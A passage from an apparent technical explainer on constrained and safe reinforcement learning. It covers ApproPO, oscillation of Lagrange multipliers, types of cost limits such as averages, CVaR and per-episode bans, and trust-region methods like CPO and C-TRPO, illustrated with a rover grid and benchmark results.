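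An ordinary learner cannot minimise this distance directly, because the distance is not a weighted sum of the measurements. But it is the largest of many weighted sums. To see this, assume for now that C is a *convex cone*, a set that one cannot leave by adding two of its vectors or by multiplying one by a non-negative number. If each measurement has an upper limit of zero, for example, C contains the vectors with no positive entry. Let Λ be the set of all vectors **λ** of length at most 1 for which **λ**·**x** ≤ 0 whenever **x** is in C. Then for any vector **x**,

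dist(**x**, C) = max over **λ** in Λ of **λ**·**x**.

To check this, let **y** be the point of C nearest to **x**. Since **λ**·**y** is at most zero, **λ**·**x** is at most **λ**·(**x** − **y**). This cannot exceed the length of **x** − **y**, which is the distance from **x** to C. The unit vector pointing from **y** to **x** attains this value. If **x** is in C, the maximum is zero.

The task is now to find

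min over μ of max over **λ** in Λ of **λ**·z̄(μ).

This is a game between two players. One chooses a mixed policy, the other chooses a direction **λ**, and the first pays the second the amount **λ**·z̄(μ). By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the payment under best play is the same whichever player chooses first. The direction can therefore come first, and the policy player then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −**λ**·**z** at each step. ApproPO repeats three steps for T rounds:

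1. Train a policy π_t to maximise the reward −**λ**_t·**z**.
2. Run π_t several times and average the results to get an estimate **ẑ**_t of its long-term measurement.
3. Move the direction to **λ**_t + η**ẑ**_t, where η is a step size, and if this lies outside Λ, replace it with the nearest vector in Λ.

At the end, ApproPO returns the mixed policy that draws one of π_1, …, π_T with equal probability.

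The average works because, if the problem is feasible, every direction has some policy that earns a combined reward of at least zero. The policy player's loss, which is the negative of this reward, is therefore never above zero. The distance between the average measurement and C equals the largest average loss that a single direction, chosen with hindsight, would have caused. The third step, a standard method called *online gradient descent*, guarantees that this hindsight loss exceeds the actual average loss by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√T. Since the actual losses are at most zero, the distance shrinks at least this fast.

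When training and measurement are imperfect, the guarantee for the resulting mixed policy μ̄ is

dist(z̄(μ̄), C) ≤ min over μ of dist(z̄(μ), C) + (B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

The first term on the right is the smallest distance that any mixed policy can achieve, which is zero if the problem is feasible. The second term shrinks with more rounds. In it, B is the greatest length of the measurement vector at a single step, so the discounted total has length at most B/(1 − γ). The error ε₀ is the amount by which each trained policy may fall short of the best combined reward, and ε₁ is the error in estimating its measurements. Running more rounds does not remove these two errors.

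The guarantee is loose for a run of realistic length. If B is 1 and γ is 0.99, the second term is about 2.2 after 2,000 rounds, while the rover's limit on hits is 0.2. The term falls to 0.01 only after a hundred million rounds. The guarantee also holds only if the learner comes within ε₀ of the best policy for every direction, which nobody can ensure for neural networks.

### A worked example

If the same two routes must have a hit probability of at most 0.2 and a return of at least −0.17, the fast route breaks the first limit and the slow route breaks the second. Each route can be described by a vector that records how far its hit probability exceeds the limit and how far its return falls short. The vector is (0.2, −0.07) for the fast route and (−0.15, 0.03) for the slow one, where positive numbers are violations. The target set contains the vectors with no positive entry, and Λ contains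 the directions with no negative entry, so the third step just replaces negative weights with zero.

ApproPO starts from a direction of zero, so both routes earn the same reward at first. We assume it picks the fast route first. The table gives the weights and rewards in each round as multiples of the step size η. If η is small, **λ** always stays within its length limit.

| Round | Weight on hits | Weight on return shortfall | Reward, fast route | Reward, slow route | Reply |
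|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | fast |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.0400 | 0.0300 | slow |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.0079 | 0.0066 | slow |
| 4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.0042 | −0.0018 | fast |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.0400 | 0.0300 | slow |

The weights in round 5 are the same as in round 2, so the algorithm keeps repeating the sequence fast, slow, slow. A rover that randomly picks the fast route a third of the time has a hit probability of 0.167 and a return of −0.167, which meets both limits, although neither route does on its own. The average over all rounds so far meets both limits from round 5 on, while the individual policies keep switching.

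Any lottery that takes the fast route between 30% and 43% of the time is feasible here. ApproPO stops at a third because it only searches for a feasible lottery, whereas the Lagrangian method reaches 43% because it maximises the return. To maximise the return with ApproPO, the designer uses binary search to find the highest required return that is still feasible. In this example, that is about −0.157, where the only feasible lottery is the one the Lagrangian method found.

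### General convex sets, and two shortcuts

Most target sets are not cones. A disc, for instance, doesn't contain all the multiples of its points. Miryoosefi and colleagues solve this by adding one more measurement, whose long-term total is the same constant κ for every policy. This lifts the disc to height κ above the origin, and the rays from the origin through the lifted disc form a cone. Every policy's extended measurement is also at height κ, so it is in the cone exactly when the original measurement is in the disc.

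The distances to the cone and to the disc can differ slightly, because the nearest point of the cone may be at another height. If κ equals the length of the longest vector in C divided by √(2δ), the distance to C is at most 1 + δ times the distance to the cone. The rover experiments used κ = 20, so the two distances differ by at most about 0.1% if no vector in C is longer than 1. A larger κ makes the distance more accurate but loosens the error bound, because B + κ replaces B in the bound.

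The algorithm would need a lot of computation if each of its thousands of rounds required full training. Miryoosefi and colleagues avoid this partly by stopping training early. When the aim is only to satisfy the constraints, the learner needs only a policy whose combined reward for the current direction is at least zero, so training can stop as soon as recent episodes reach that level. If no such policy exists for some direction, the problem has no solution. In practice, the algorithm reports the problem as infeasible when training runs too long, though the learner may have failed to find a policy that exists.

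The second shortcut is to store every trained policy with its estimated measurements. The algorithm can then compute a stored policy's combined reward under a new direction as a single weighted sum, and it reuses the policy if that sum is high enough. If no stored policy qualifies, training starts from the best one.

### The rover experiment

Miryoosefi and colleagues compared ApproPO with RCPO on the rover grid, with the same limit on hits. RCPO maximised the return, while ApproPO only had to reach a required return. Both trained their policies using advantage actor-critic with the same settings. The researchers tried several step sizes for the weights, each a power of ten, and reported the best one for each method.

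Averaged over 25 runs, ApproPO met the limit on hits and reached a return similar to RCPO's in a similar number of steps, about 8,000. It did so with and without the additional requirement of even coverage, which RCPO cannot enforce. With that requirement, the rover covered the upper-right triangle of the grid more evenly. The maps of the rover's visits come from a single run of each version, after 12,000 steps.

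Miryoosefi and colleagues set the coverage limit at 0.12 so that ApproPO would not meet it without the constraint. The constraint therefore caused the rover's more even coverage. But the experiment does not show how even the coverage could become, or how much return the rover would lose with each further improvement.

A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the work, questioned whether comparing the methods after equal numbers of samples was fair. RCPO makes one small adjustment per step in the environment, while ApproPO may do much more computing with the same data. In their reply, Miryoosefi and colleagues reported that ApproPO ran for 2,000 rounds but never needed more than 61 training calls, because it reused stored policies in the other rounds. They named memory as the main extra requirement, but little was needed here because each policy consisted of 8,704 numbers.

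The experiment supports the claim that ApproPO can match a Lagrangian method on separate limits and also impose a kind of constraint that the Lagrangian method cannot. It is less informative about harder problems because the policies were tiny networks and the environment had only 64 cells. Miryoosefi and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. A robot with a large network might need long training for each new direction, and its stored policies would take far more memory.

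### Why the multiplier oscillates

The learner in the two-route example switches as soon as the other route becomes better. A real learner needs time to change its policy, and the multiplier keeps changing in the meantime. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, observe that the multiplier equals its starting value plus the step size times the sum of all past violations. Engineers call this *integral control*, and it responds late because a long history of violations outweighs the latest measurement.

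Suppose the step size is 0.01 and the learner needs 100 updates to unlearn the fast route. After λ passes the critical value of 0.29, it keeps rising by 0.002 per update and reaches 0.49 before the rover changes route. The slow route lowers λ by only 0.0015 per update, so λ takes another 133 updates to return to 0.29, and the rover is needlessly cautious during them. The same delay then occurs in the other direction.

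Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw this kind of delay when training an agent on the monitoring problem. The multiplier for one region passed its critical value after about 382,000 training runs, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. Changing the step size alone does not solve the problem. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent violates the limit if the multiplier reacts too slowly and becomes too cautious if it reacts too strongly.

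*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) borrows a remedy from control engineering. It calculates the penalty from the sum of past violations plus two terms, one proportional to the current violation and one to its rate of change. The first term disappears as soon as the agent meets the limit, and the second raises the penalty while the agent is still approaching the limit. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards.

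This method adds two more settings to tune, and its benefit is disputed. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival approach, found no significant difference between this method and a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On one task, where a simulated car has to reach a goal, the average safety cost was 13.7 with the extra terms and 16.7 without them, and the return was the same.

Zhang and colleagues go further by giving the agent a temporary limit that starts at its current cost and gradually tightens to the real one. This keeps the multiplier from growing large while the policy is still far from safe. Their method also keeps a running estimate of the disturbances that noise and policy changes cause, and corrects the multiplier for them. They report up to 74% fewer violations during training and average costs up to 67% lower, with competitive returns. The gradual tightening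 allows some violations early on by design, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a physical robot.

Damping matters even more when the best solution is a single point that no fixed penalty can reach, as in the angle problem, where the correct answer was at the top of the arch formed by the penalised objective. Ramirez and colleagues explain that the plain multiplier method does not converge there. After they added a strong enough term for the current violation, the method found the correct angle of 30 degrees, as well as the correct angles for the seven other limits they list. They show that this term is equivalent to an additional penalty on the squared violation, which turns the top of the arch into a dip. The designer again has to set the strength of the term.

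Oscillation is worse with many multipliers. Some methods enforce a limit in each state, instead of on average, by using a neural network to assign every state its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such a network can spread high penalties from a hazard to safe states nearby, and that this worsens the oscillation. It again uses immediate feedback from the current violation to counter this.

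### Getting a single policy out of training

If the multiplier keeps swinging, the last policy may be bad even if the average is good. A designer can deploy the average instead, as ApproPO does, but has to keep all the policies and draw one for each episode. Averaging the networks' parameters does not work because, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note, the guarantees apply to the average of the policies' behaviour, and a network with averaged parameters generally behaves differently.

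The method in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) also returns such a lottery, for agents that must learn from recorded data. To decide when to stop, it computes how well the current lottery does against the worst multipliers for it, and how well the best policy does against the average multipliers so far. The true optimum lies between these two values, so a small gap proves that the lottery is nearly optimal. But the method has to estimate both values from recorded data without running any of the policies, and errors in those estimates can make the proof invalid.

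A lottery doesn't need a separate policy for every round. *A Policy Efficient Reduction Approach to Convex Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an algorithm that keeps at most m + 1 policies for m measurements. This is possible because any weighted average of vectors with m entries is also a weighted average of at most m + 1 of them. On a navigation task, the algorithm reduced memory use to about a tenth. On the rover grid, it would need at most three policies for the limits on hits and return, compared with up to 61 trained policies in ApproPO's store. Adding coverage brings the number of measurements to 66, so the cap of 67 policies would not guarantee any saving.

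Storage is not the only problem with a lottery. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that a lottery meets the limits only on average over the draw, and that the policy it draws may break them badly. In the worked example, a third of all episodes use the route with a hit probability of 0.4. They therefore want training to converge to one policy that meets the limits by itself. That policy may still choose its actions at random, as solutions to constrained problems often must.

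Lu and colleagues rely on a bonus for acting unpredictably, measured by entropy, that many practical learners already receive. With this bonus, each λ has exactly one best policy. Suppose the choice of route is the rover's only decision and the bonus has weight 0.01. At a λ of about 0.294, the best policy takes the fast route 43% of the time and has a hit probability of exactly 0.2, which is the limit. The multiplier λ can therefore stay at this value. In an experiment with one repeated choice between two actions, a standard method kept oscillating, while their method settled on the constrained optimum.

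Earlier proofs of this kind often assumed that every state has some chance of being the starting state. This doesn't hold for the rover, which always starts in the same corner. Without this assumption, Lu and colleagues show that the number of policy updates needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε² if the algorithm solves the policy problem almost exactly before each change of λ, so halving the error takes about 4 times as many updates. If the algorithm starts from a well-trained policy and makes only one policy update each time, the number grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, and halving the error takes about 11 times as many. An earlier method that also avoided the assumption, but covered only episodes of fixed length, had a rate of 1/ε^10, so halving the error would take about a thousand times as many.

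These rates apply to policies stored as tables and, under further conditions, to policies built on a fixed list of features. They do not cover deep networks, where oscillation is most troublesome. They also require that some policy exists that meets every limit with room to spare, and the less room there is, the larger the multipliers can get.

### Letting the agent see the multiplier

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the policies keep switching and make use of it. They treat the multipliers as part of the state, so the policy chooses actions based on both the agent's situation and the current penalties. In training, they sample many values of the multipliers and teach one network to maximise the combined reward for each. After training, the multipliers keep changing by the usual rule while the agent acts.

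The multiplier thus records unmet requirements. When the agent neglects a region, that region's multiplier grows until going there becomes the best action. Because the network has already learned what to do at every multiplier value, the agent can switch at once, without the delay of 8,000 runs. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, if training succeeds, the long-run averages in a single run meet every requirement with probability one. The objective comes within a fixed margin of the best possible value, and a smaller step size narrows that margin.

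They tested this with an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. The agent met all four requirements in all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps each. A lottery between policies could not ensure this, because it might pick one that ignores a region for the whole run. But the method's guarantee applies to long runs, so the agent may fall short for a while before the multiplier corrects it.

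The method suits tasks that go on indefinitely better than tasks like the rover's, where a crash ends the episode and leaves no time to make up for it. The rover could still carry its multiplier from one episode to the next. With the two routes and the limit on hits as the only constraint, it would then take about three fast trips for every four slow ones. An operator could rely on the resulting crash rate over many trips, but each fast trip would be as dangerous as before.

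*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the idea to groups of agents that coordinate their multipliers by exchanging information over a network. In theory, the multipliers converge to their best values if the step size shrinks over time. The experiments use a fixed step size, so the multipliers stay close to those values but don't settle on them. This matters less than in ordinary Lagrangian training because the method relies on the multipliers changing.

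A multiplier that changes during learning also makes the learning itself harder, because every change alters the reward that the agent is trying to maximise. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, avoid this by recording the accumulated violation *z* in the state instead. Their reward is

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the accumulated violation after the step and Φ is a fixed function. Φ is zero as long as there is no accumulated violation, then curves upwards, and finally rises in a straight line. An action that adds to the violation therefore brings a penalty, which is larger when much violation has already built up. The slope of Φ plays the part of the multiplier, but the reward function never changes. Over a whole run the terms in Φ cancel except for the last, so the agent earns its ordinary reward minus a penalty for the violation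 left at the end.

Yu and colleagues prove that, in continuing tasks where the agent can return to any important state, the total violation and the total reward lost during learning grow no faster than √T over T steps, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound for an efficient algorithm under comparably weak assumptions was T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, this lowers the bound on average violation per step after a million steps from 0.01 to 0.001.

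"Efficient" here means that the computing time grows as a power of the size of the problem, which can still be far too long. A direct implementation needs on the order of S²A·T^2.5 operations for S states, A actions and T steps. With 64 states, four actions and a million steps, that is more than 10^19 operations. The method also stores its estimates in tables and requires as input the amount of slack the limits leave.

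## How are unsafe actions limited, and what does such a limit still permit?

To limit an unsafe action, a designer first has to make it countable. The usual way is an *indicator cost*:

c(s, a) = 1 if action *a* is unsafe in state *s*, and 0 if not.

The indicator can also mark an outcome, such as the rover driving into a rock in the experiment by Miryoosefi and colleagues. Without discounting, the indicator's expected total is the average number of unsafe events per episode, which for the rover is its crash probability. If unsafe events can recur, dividing the average total by the number of steps gives a rate. A robot that spends 25 of every 1,000 steps inside a marked hazard has a rate of 2.5%.

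A limit on this average does not restrict how the unsafe events are distributed across episodes or over time, so an agent that maximises return will adopt whichever distribution gives the highest return.

### What an average permits

Suppose the cost is the number of seconds a warehouse robot leans against a shelf during an episode. One policy leans for one second in every episode. Another leans for 100 seconds in one episode out of a hundred and never touches the shelf in the others. Both have an average cost of 1, so both satisfy a limit of 1 on the average, although only the second is likely to bring the shelf down.

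Crashes can't vary in size like this, but the risk of crashing can still be uneven. For example, a rover could choose by a fair coin flip between a policy that crashes in 40% of episodes and one that never crashes, which averages 20% and meets its limit. Risk can also be uneven without a coin flip, because the average is taken over starting conditions too. A delivery robot that serves five buildings equally often, but always crashes in one and never in the others, also has a crash rate of 20%. A separate limit for each building would rule this policy out, but the designer would have to think of separating the buildings.

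The limit also applies per episode. A rover that crashes with probability 0.2 on each trip has an 89% chance of at least one crash in ten trips.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues that a positive limit on average cost is appropriate for things like battery use or wear, where some cost is acceptable if the average stays low. It argues that such a limit is the wrong requirement when any cost means a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person.

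### What discounting permits

Discounting lets the rover crash late in every episode and still stay within its limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 300 counts as only 0.05 of a crash. A designer chooses the discount factor based on how much they prefer early rewards to late ones, but they seldom have a reason to care less about a late crash.

The effect is larger in tasks that never end. A policy that acts safely for 500 steps and then unsafely at every step forever has a discounted total of about 0.66. A policy that acts unsafely at a random 1% of steps has a discounted total of 1, so a limit of 0.7 permits the first policy and rules out the second. Yu and colleagues point out more generally that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the corresponding bound on the long-run average.

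The remedy is to discount the reward but not the cost. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) defines its limits this way. This works for episodes of bounded length. In an endless task, the total cost can grow without bound, so the designer has to limit the average cost per step, and algorithms for that are harder to design.

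### Limits on the bad episodes

Stricter limits depend on how the cost varies between episodes. Let D be the undiscounted total cost of one episode. The table shows the results of applying four kinds of limit to the two warehouse policies, each with a threshold of 1.

| What the limit applies to | Formula | One second in every episode | 100 seconds in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average episode | E[D] ≤ 1 | meets it | meets it |
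| Quantile | P(D > 1) ≤ 0.05 | meets it | meets it |
| Mean of the worst 5% | CVaR(D) ≤ 1 | meets it | breaks it, at 20 |
| Every episode | P(D > 1) = 0 | meets it | breaks it |

The *quantile* limit, also known as a chance constraint or a limit on the *value at risk* (VaR), caps the share of episodes that may exceed the threshold, but not how far they may exceed it. The second policy would still pass even if it leaned on the shelf for an hour in its bad episodes.

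This limit is also hard to train with. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) notes that the value at risk is generally nonconvex and hard to compute. It also gives little guidance to a learner that improves its policy in small steps, because cutting the bad episodes from 100 seconds to 50 leaves the share of bad episodes unchanged.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the quantile with something smoother, computed from the mean and variance of the cost. By Cantelli's inequality, P(D > d) is at most α whenever

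mean + √((1 − α)/α) × standard deviation ≤ d.

For α = 0.05 the square root is about 4.4. The second warehouse policy has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 10, so the left side is about 44 and the policy fails this stricter condition, although it meets the quantile limit itself. The extra caution is welcome here because the bad episodes are severe, but in other cases it would exclude harmless policies.

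The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes severity into account directly. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the expected cost in the worst share α of cases. A formula that also handles ties is

CVaR(D) = min over ν of [ν + E[max(0, D − ν)]/α].

For the second warehouse policy, one in five of the worst 5% of episodes has a cost of 100 and the rest have none, so their mean cost is 20. The CVaR is never below the corresponding quantile, so keeping it under the threshold also keeps the share of episodes above the threshold to at most α. The CVaR is also convex, which makes it easier to optimise than the quantile.

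Estimating the CVaR takes more data than estimating the mean, because the estimate depends mostly on the worst episodes. With α at 5%, a hundred episodes provide only five of these. A limit on the CVaR still permits disasters if they are rare enough. If the 100-second episode came up once in 2,000 episodes, the mean of the worst 5% would be exactly 1 and the policy would pass.

The span over which the cost is measured also matters. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the CVaR to the cost of single steps in an endless task, and notes that this measure cannot distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters of them. A hundred separate seconds against the shelf would count the same as a hundred in a row.

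The rover's limit on the average already caps the share of episodes with a crash, so the quantile and the CVaR add nothing. If a share *p* of episodes end in a crash, the CVaR is *p*/α, up to a maximum of 1, so it only rescales *p*. The coin flip between a reckless policy and a careful one therefore meets or breaks the limit just as any other policy with a 20% crash rate would.

### Limits on every episode

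In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) want the limit to hold with probability one. They give the example of landing a plane, where a 0.99 probability of success may not be enough.

An agent can only respect such a limit if it knows how much of its allowance it has already used. Suppose a robot may take at most three steps per episode on rough ground, and it reaches a shortcut with two rough steps. It can use the shortcut if it has taken at most one rough step so far. Otherwise, it has to go round. A policy based only on the robot's position must treat both cases alike. This is why, as Jiang and colleagues observe, the best policy under a limit that must hold in every episode generally depends on the agent's history.

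Sootla and colleagues put the relevant part of the history into the state. They add a variable *z*, the remaining safety budget, which starts at the limit *d* and falls by the cost of each step. Leaving out discounting, this is

z₀ = d, and z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t.

The agent earns its normal reward while *z* is at or above zero, and should in principle receive an infinite penalty once *z* is below zero. The state and the reward then include the constraint, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent. If training starts from many different budgets, one policy learns to act under all of them.

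Learners can't handle infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite one. The guarantee is then approximate, and Jiang and colleagues show how good the approximation is for a closely related scheme. They subtract λD from the return of every episode whose cost exceeds *d*. Let R₀ be the best return without any limit and R₁ the best return of a policy that never exceeds it. A policy that never exceeds the limit pays no penalty, so the best policy under the penalty must earn at least R₁ after penalties. It can't earn more than R₀ before them. Its average penalty is therefore at most R₀ − R₁. Since every bad episode incurs a penalty of more than λd, we get

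P(D > d) ≤ (R₀ − R₁)/(λd).

If R₀ is 100, R₁ is 80 and *d* is 10, a λ of 40 keeps the share of bad episodes to at most 5%. Designers rarely know R₀ and R₁ in advance, and a λ large enough for the guarantee may make the agent more cautious than it needs to be. In practice, Jiang and colleagues start with a large λ and lower it by 5% at a time while the worst recent episode is within the limit. This again takes some searching, but every λ above the bound satisfies the quantile limit.

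An every-episode limit of 3 still allows three unsafe steps in each episode. Only a limit of zero amounts to a ban. At zero, it no longer matters whether the limit applies to the average or to every episode. Costs are never negative, so if the average is zero, every episode has zero cost, apart from episodes that occur with probability zero. Wagner and colleagues use this to state a ban in the standard form, as a limit of zero on expected discounted cost. Discounting doesn't weaken the ban, because even a late crash makes the total positive.

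Requiring zero crashes may leave no feasible policy that reaches the goal. The rover slips with probability 0.05 in one of four possible directions, so each step next to a rock carries a 1.25% risk of hitting it. If every route to the goal passes a rock, the rover can guarantee zero crashes only by staying away from the goal.

### Bans on single actions

A designer who knows which actions are unsafe in which states can forbid them directly, by requiring

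π(a | s) = 0 for every forbidden pair of state *s* and action *a*.

Banning a list of unsafe actions avoids averages, but the list is hard to draw up. An action can be harmless in itself and still leave the agent with no safe action later, as when a car accelerates towards a wall until it can no longer stop. The ban has to cover the acceleration too, and identifying such actions requires looking ahead.

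A *shield* is a program that checks each action the agent proposes as it runs, predicts where the action could lead and replaces it if that could be unsafe. Wagner and colleagues note that shields typically need an accurate model of the environment and can take a lot of computation. If the model leaves out the slips, the shield will let the rover drive right beside the rocks.

One can also derive limits for single steps from a limit on the whole episode, so that an agent that meets all of them also meets the original. Jiang and colleagues observe that these limits are typically stricter than the original and can therefore reduce return. For example, an allowance of three rough steps per episode, divided over 300 steps, would allow only 0.01 of a rough step at each one, so the agent could never take the shortcut.

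### Safety while learning

The limits so far have applied to the policy that training produces. But a robot learning in a factory can do damage before training ends. *Safe exploration* requires the policies the agent uses during training to meet the limit too.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf measure failures of this kind by *cost regret*. After each update *k* of the policy, one takes the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't, and adds up the results:

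cost regret = Σ_k max(0, J_c(π_k) − d).

Without the maximum, cautious policies would cancel out dangerous ones. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows such cancelling in a comparison of two algorithms over 2,000 updates and ten runs. One algorithm never broke a limit, even with the trial policies it used to gather data. The other met the limits almost exactly on average over the second half of training, in line with its theoretical guarantee, but broke them at about two thirds of its updates.

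The best-known method for keeping every policy within the limit comes from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO). Their example is a robot arm that learns to assemble a product next to people. CPO changes the policy in small steps, and each step works as follows:

1. Run the current policy π_k and estimate how much each action raises or lowers the future reward and the future cost, compared with what the policy does on average. These differences are the *advantages*, A_r and A_c.
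2. Among the policies that differ little from π_k, find the one with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost meets the limit:

J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d.

3. If there is no such policy nearby, ignore the reward and reduce the cost.

The *trust region* is the set of policies that differ little from the current one. CPO measures the difference by the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities and keeps it below a small number δ. It does this because the prediction in the second step uses the states that the current policy visits. A very different policy would visit other states, making the prediction unreliable.

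Achiam and colleagues prove that if π_k is within the limit, the next policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any single state. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.01, the theorem permits an excess of 14. The bound explains why small steps are safe, but the steps that people use in practice are too large for it to promise much.

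The guarantee also assumes exact estimates and covers only each policy's average cost. Any policy used during training may therefore still crash in some episodes, and the loopholes created by averaging and discounting remain. Tangri and Calliess extend the analysis to quantile limits, which partly addresses this problem.

### A recent method and its results

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, report that CPO tends to swing around the limit and overshoot it. They blame noisy estimates and the fact that the limit has no effect on the update until the policy is close to it. Their own method, C-TRPO, builds the limit into the trust region by changing how it measures the difference between two policies. To the KL divergence it adds

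β[φ(x′) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(x′ − x)],

where *x* and *x′* are the slack of the old and the new policy, that is, how far their expected costs lie below the limit. β is a weight, and φ is a function such as −log *x* that gets steeper as the slack runs out.

Suppose the limit is 25, the current cost is 20 and β is 1. With the logarithm, lowering the cost to 16 adds 0.21 to the distance, raising it to 24 adds 0.81, and raising it to 24.9 adds 2.9. A cost of 25 is infinitely far away. A trust region of any finite size therefore contains only policies within the limit, and steps towards the limit get shorter as the agent approaches it. In their experiments, Milosevic and colleagues used φ(x) = x log x, which rises less sharply, and treated every policy predicted to exceed the limit as infinitely distant.

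If C-TRPO started from a safe policy and could compute this distance exactly, it would never break the limit. In practice it has to estimate the costs, so it sometimes breaks the limit. When that happens, it trains only to reduce the cost until it reaches 80% of the limit, so that the policy doesn't keep crossing back and forth over the limit.

Milosevic and colleagues tested C-TRPO against nine other methods on Safety Gymnasium, the extended successor to Safety Gym. In four tasks, a robot must move forward without going too fast, and in four others it must navigate around hazards. Each method had ten million steps and five runs per task. The table compares C-TRPO with CPO. The benchmark's usual cost limit is 25.

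| Task | Return, CPO | Return, C-TRPO | Final cost, CPO | Final cost, C-TRPO | Cost regret, CPO | Cost regret, C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 3,107 | 3,099 | 25.1 | 18.8 | 1,324 | 244 |
| HalfCheetah, speed | 2,824 | 2,834 | 23.1 | 20.0 | 1,142 | 105 |
| Hopper, speed | 1,696 | 1,669 | 25.7 | 20.4 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5,570 | 5,513 | 16.2 | 12.2 | 117 | 186 |
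| Racecar, circle | 29.8 | 30.3 | 23.1 | 21.7 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| Point robot, goal | 20.4 | 20.9 | 28.2 | 29.6 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
| Car, buttons | 1.1 | 1.0 | 33.5 | 36.8 | 6,067 | 6,300 |
| Point robot, pushing | 0.7 | 0.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 2,701 | 2,626 |

On three of the speed tasks, C-TRPO reduced the cost regret by 70% to 91% with almost no loss of return. On the last three tasks in the table it made little difference, and the final policies exceeded the cost limit. Milosevic and colleagues nevertheless class C-TRPO as probably safe at the end of training. They base this on an average pooled over all tasks and runs, in which costs below the limit on the speed tasks can offset costs above the limit on other tasks.

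*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compares C-TRPO with a new method, also called CSPO, on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. C-TRPO stayed within the limit on all five speed tasks but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, ending at 28.3, 28.9 and 34.8. CSPO ended below 25 on all nine. It adds a correction to the Lagrange multiplier while the policy is over the limit, and makes the correction stronger where the cost responds only weakly to changes in the policy. CSPO also earned more reward than C-TRPO on every navigation task, though clearly less on HalfCheetah (2,008 against 2,749). Belouadah and colleagues set the strength of the correction separately for speed and navigation tasks, so some of CSPO's advantage may come from tuning.

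These results are for a limit that allows a fair amount of unsafe behaviour. Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero and counted the episodes without a violation. On a hard version of the task in which the point robot must reach goals, C-TRPO avoided violations in the most episodes (88%), but its average return was −2.5, so it stayed safe by hardly attempting the task. CUP had a return of 7.2 but avoided violations in only 15% of episodes. Wagner and colleagues' own method, SB-TRPO, avoided them in 68% of episodes and had a return of 2.4.

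One explanation for the low returns of CPO and C-TRPO is their recovery step, which reduces the cost and ignores the reward whenever the cost is above the limit. When the limit is zero, the cost is almost always above it, so most updates are recovery steps. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only 75% of the possible cost reduction and uses the remaining freedom to raise the return. In Lagrangian methods, the multiplier can only rise when the limit is zero, because the cost can never fall below the limit. None of the eleven methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

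### Why trial and error cannot teach an agent never to err

Better algorithms can't fully close this gap for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about the dangers. Two versions of the rover's grid could differ in only one cell, which holds a rock in the first and is empty in the second. The rover can't work out which grid it is in from what it observes elsewhere. If it must never hit a rock in either grid, it can never enter that cell, even when the cell is empty and lies on the best route. If every neighbouring cell might hold a rock, it can't make its first move.

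A positive limit lets the agent make some mistakes and learn from them. With a limit of 0.2, for example, a rover may hit rocks in up to a fifth of its episodes and learn where they are. If the limit were zero, it would have to learn this without hitting any.

A common way to limit unsafe actions during learning is to start from a policy that is already safe, with some assurance that small changes to it have small effects. If the current policy has an expected cost of 20, the limit is 25, and changing a setting of the policy by one unit alters the cost by at most 50, then a change of up to 0.1 units is safe. If the limit is zero, a safe policy has no slack, so this reasoning permits no change. An indicator cost adds to the difficulty because it stays at zero until the crash and so gives no warning. A designer can also record a quantity that does give warning, such as the distance to the nearest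 rock, and set a limit on that.

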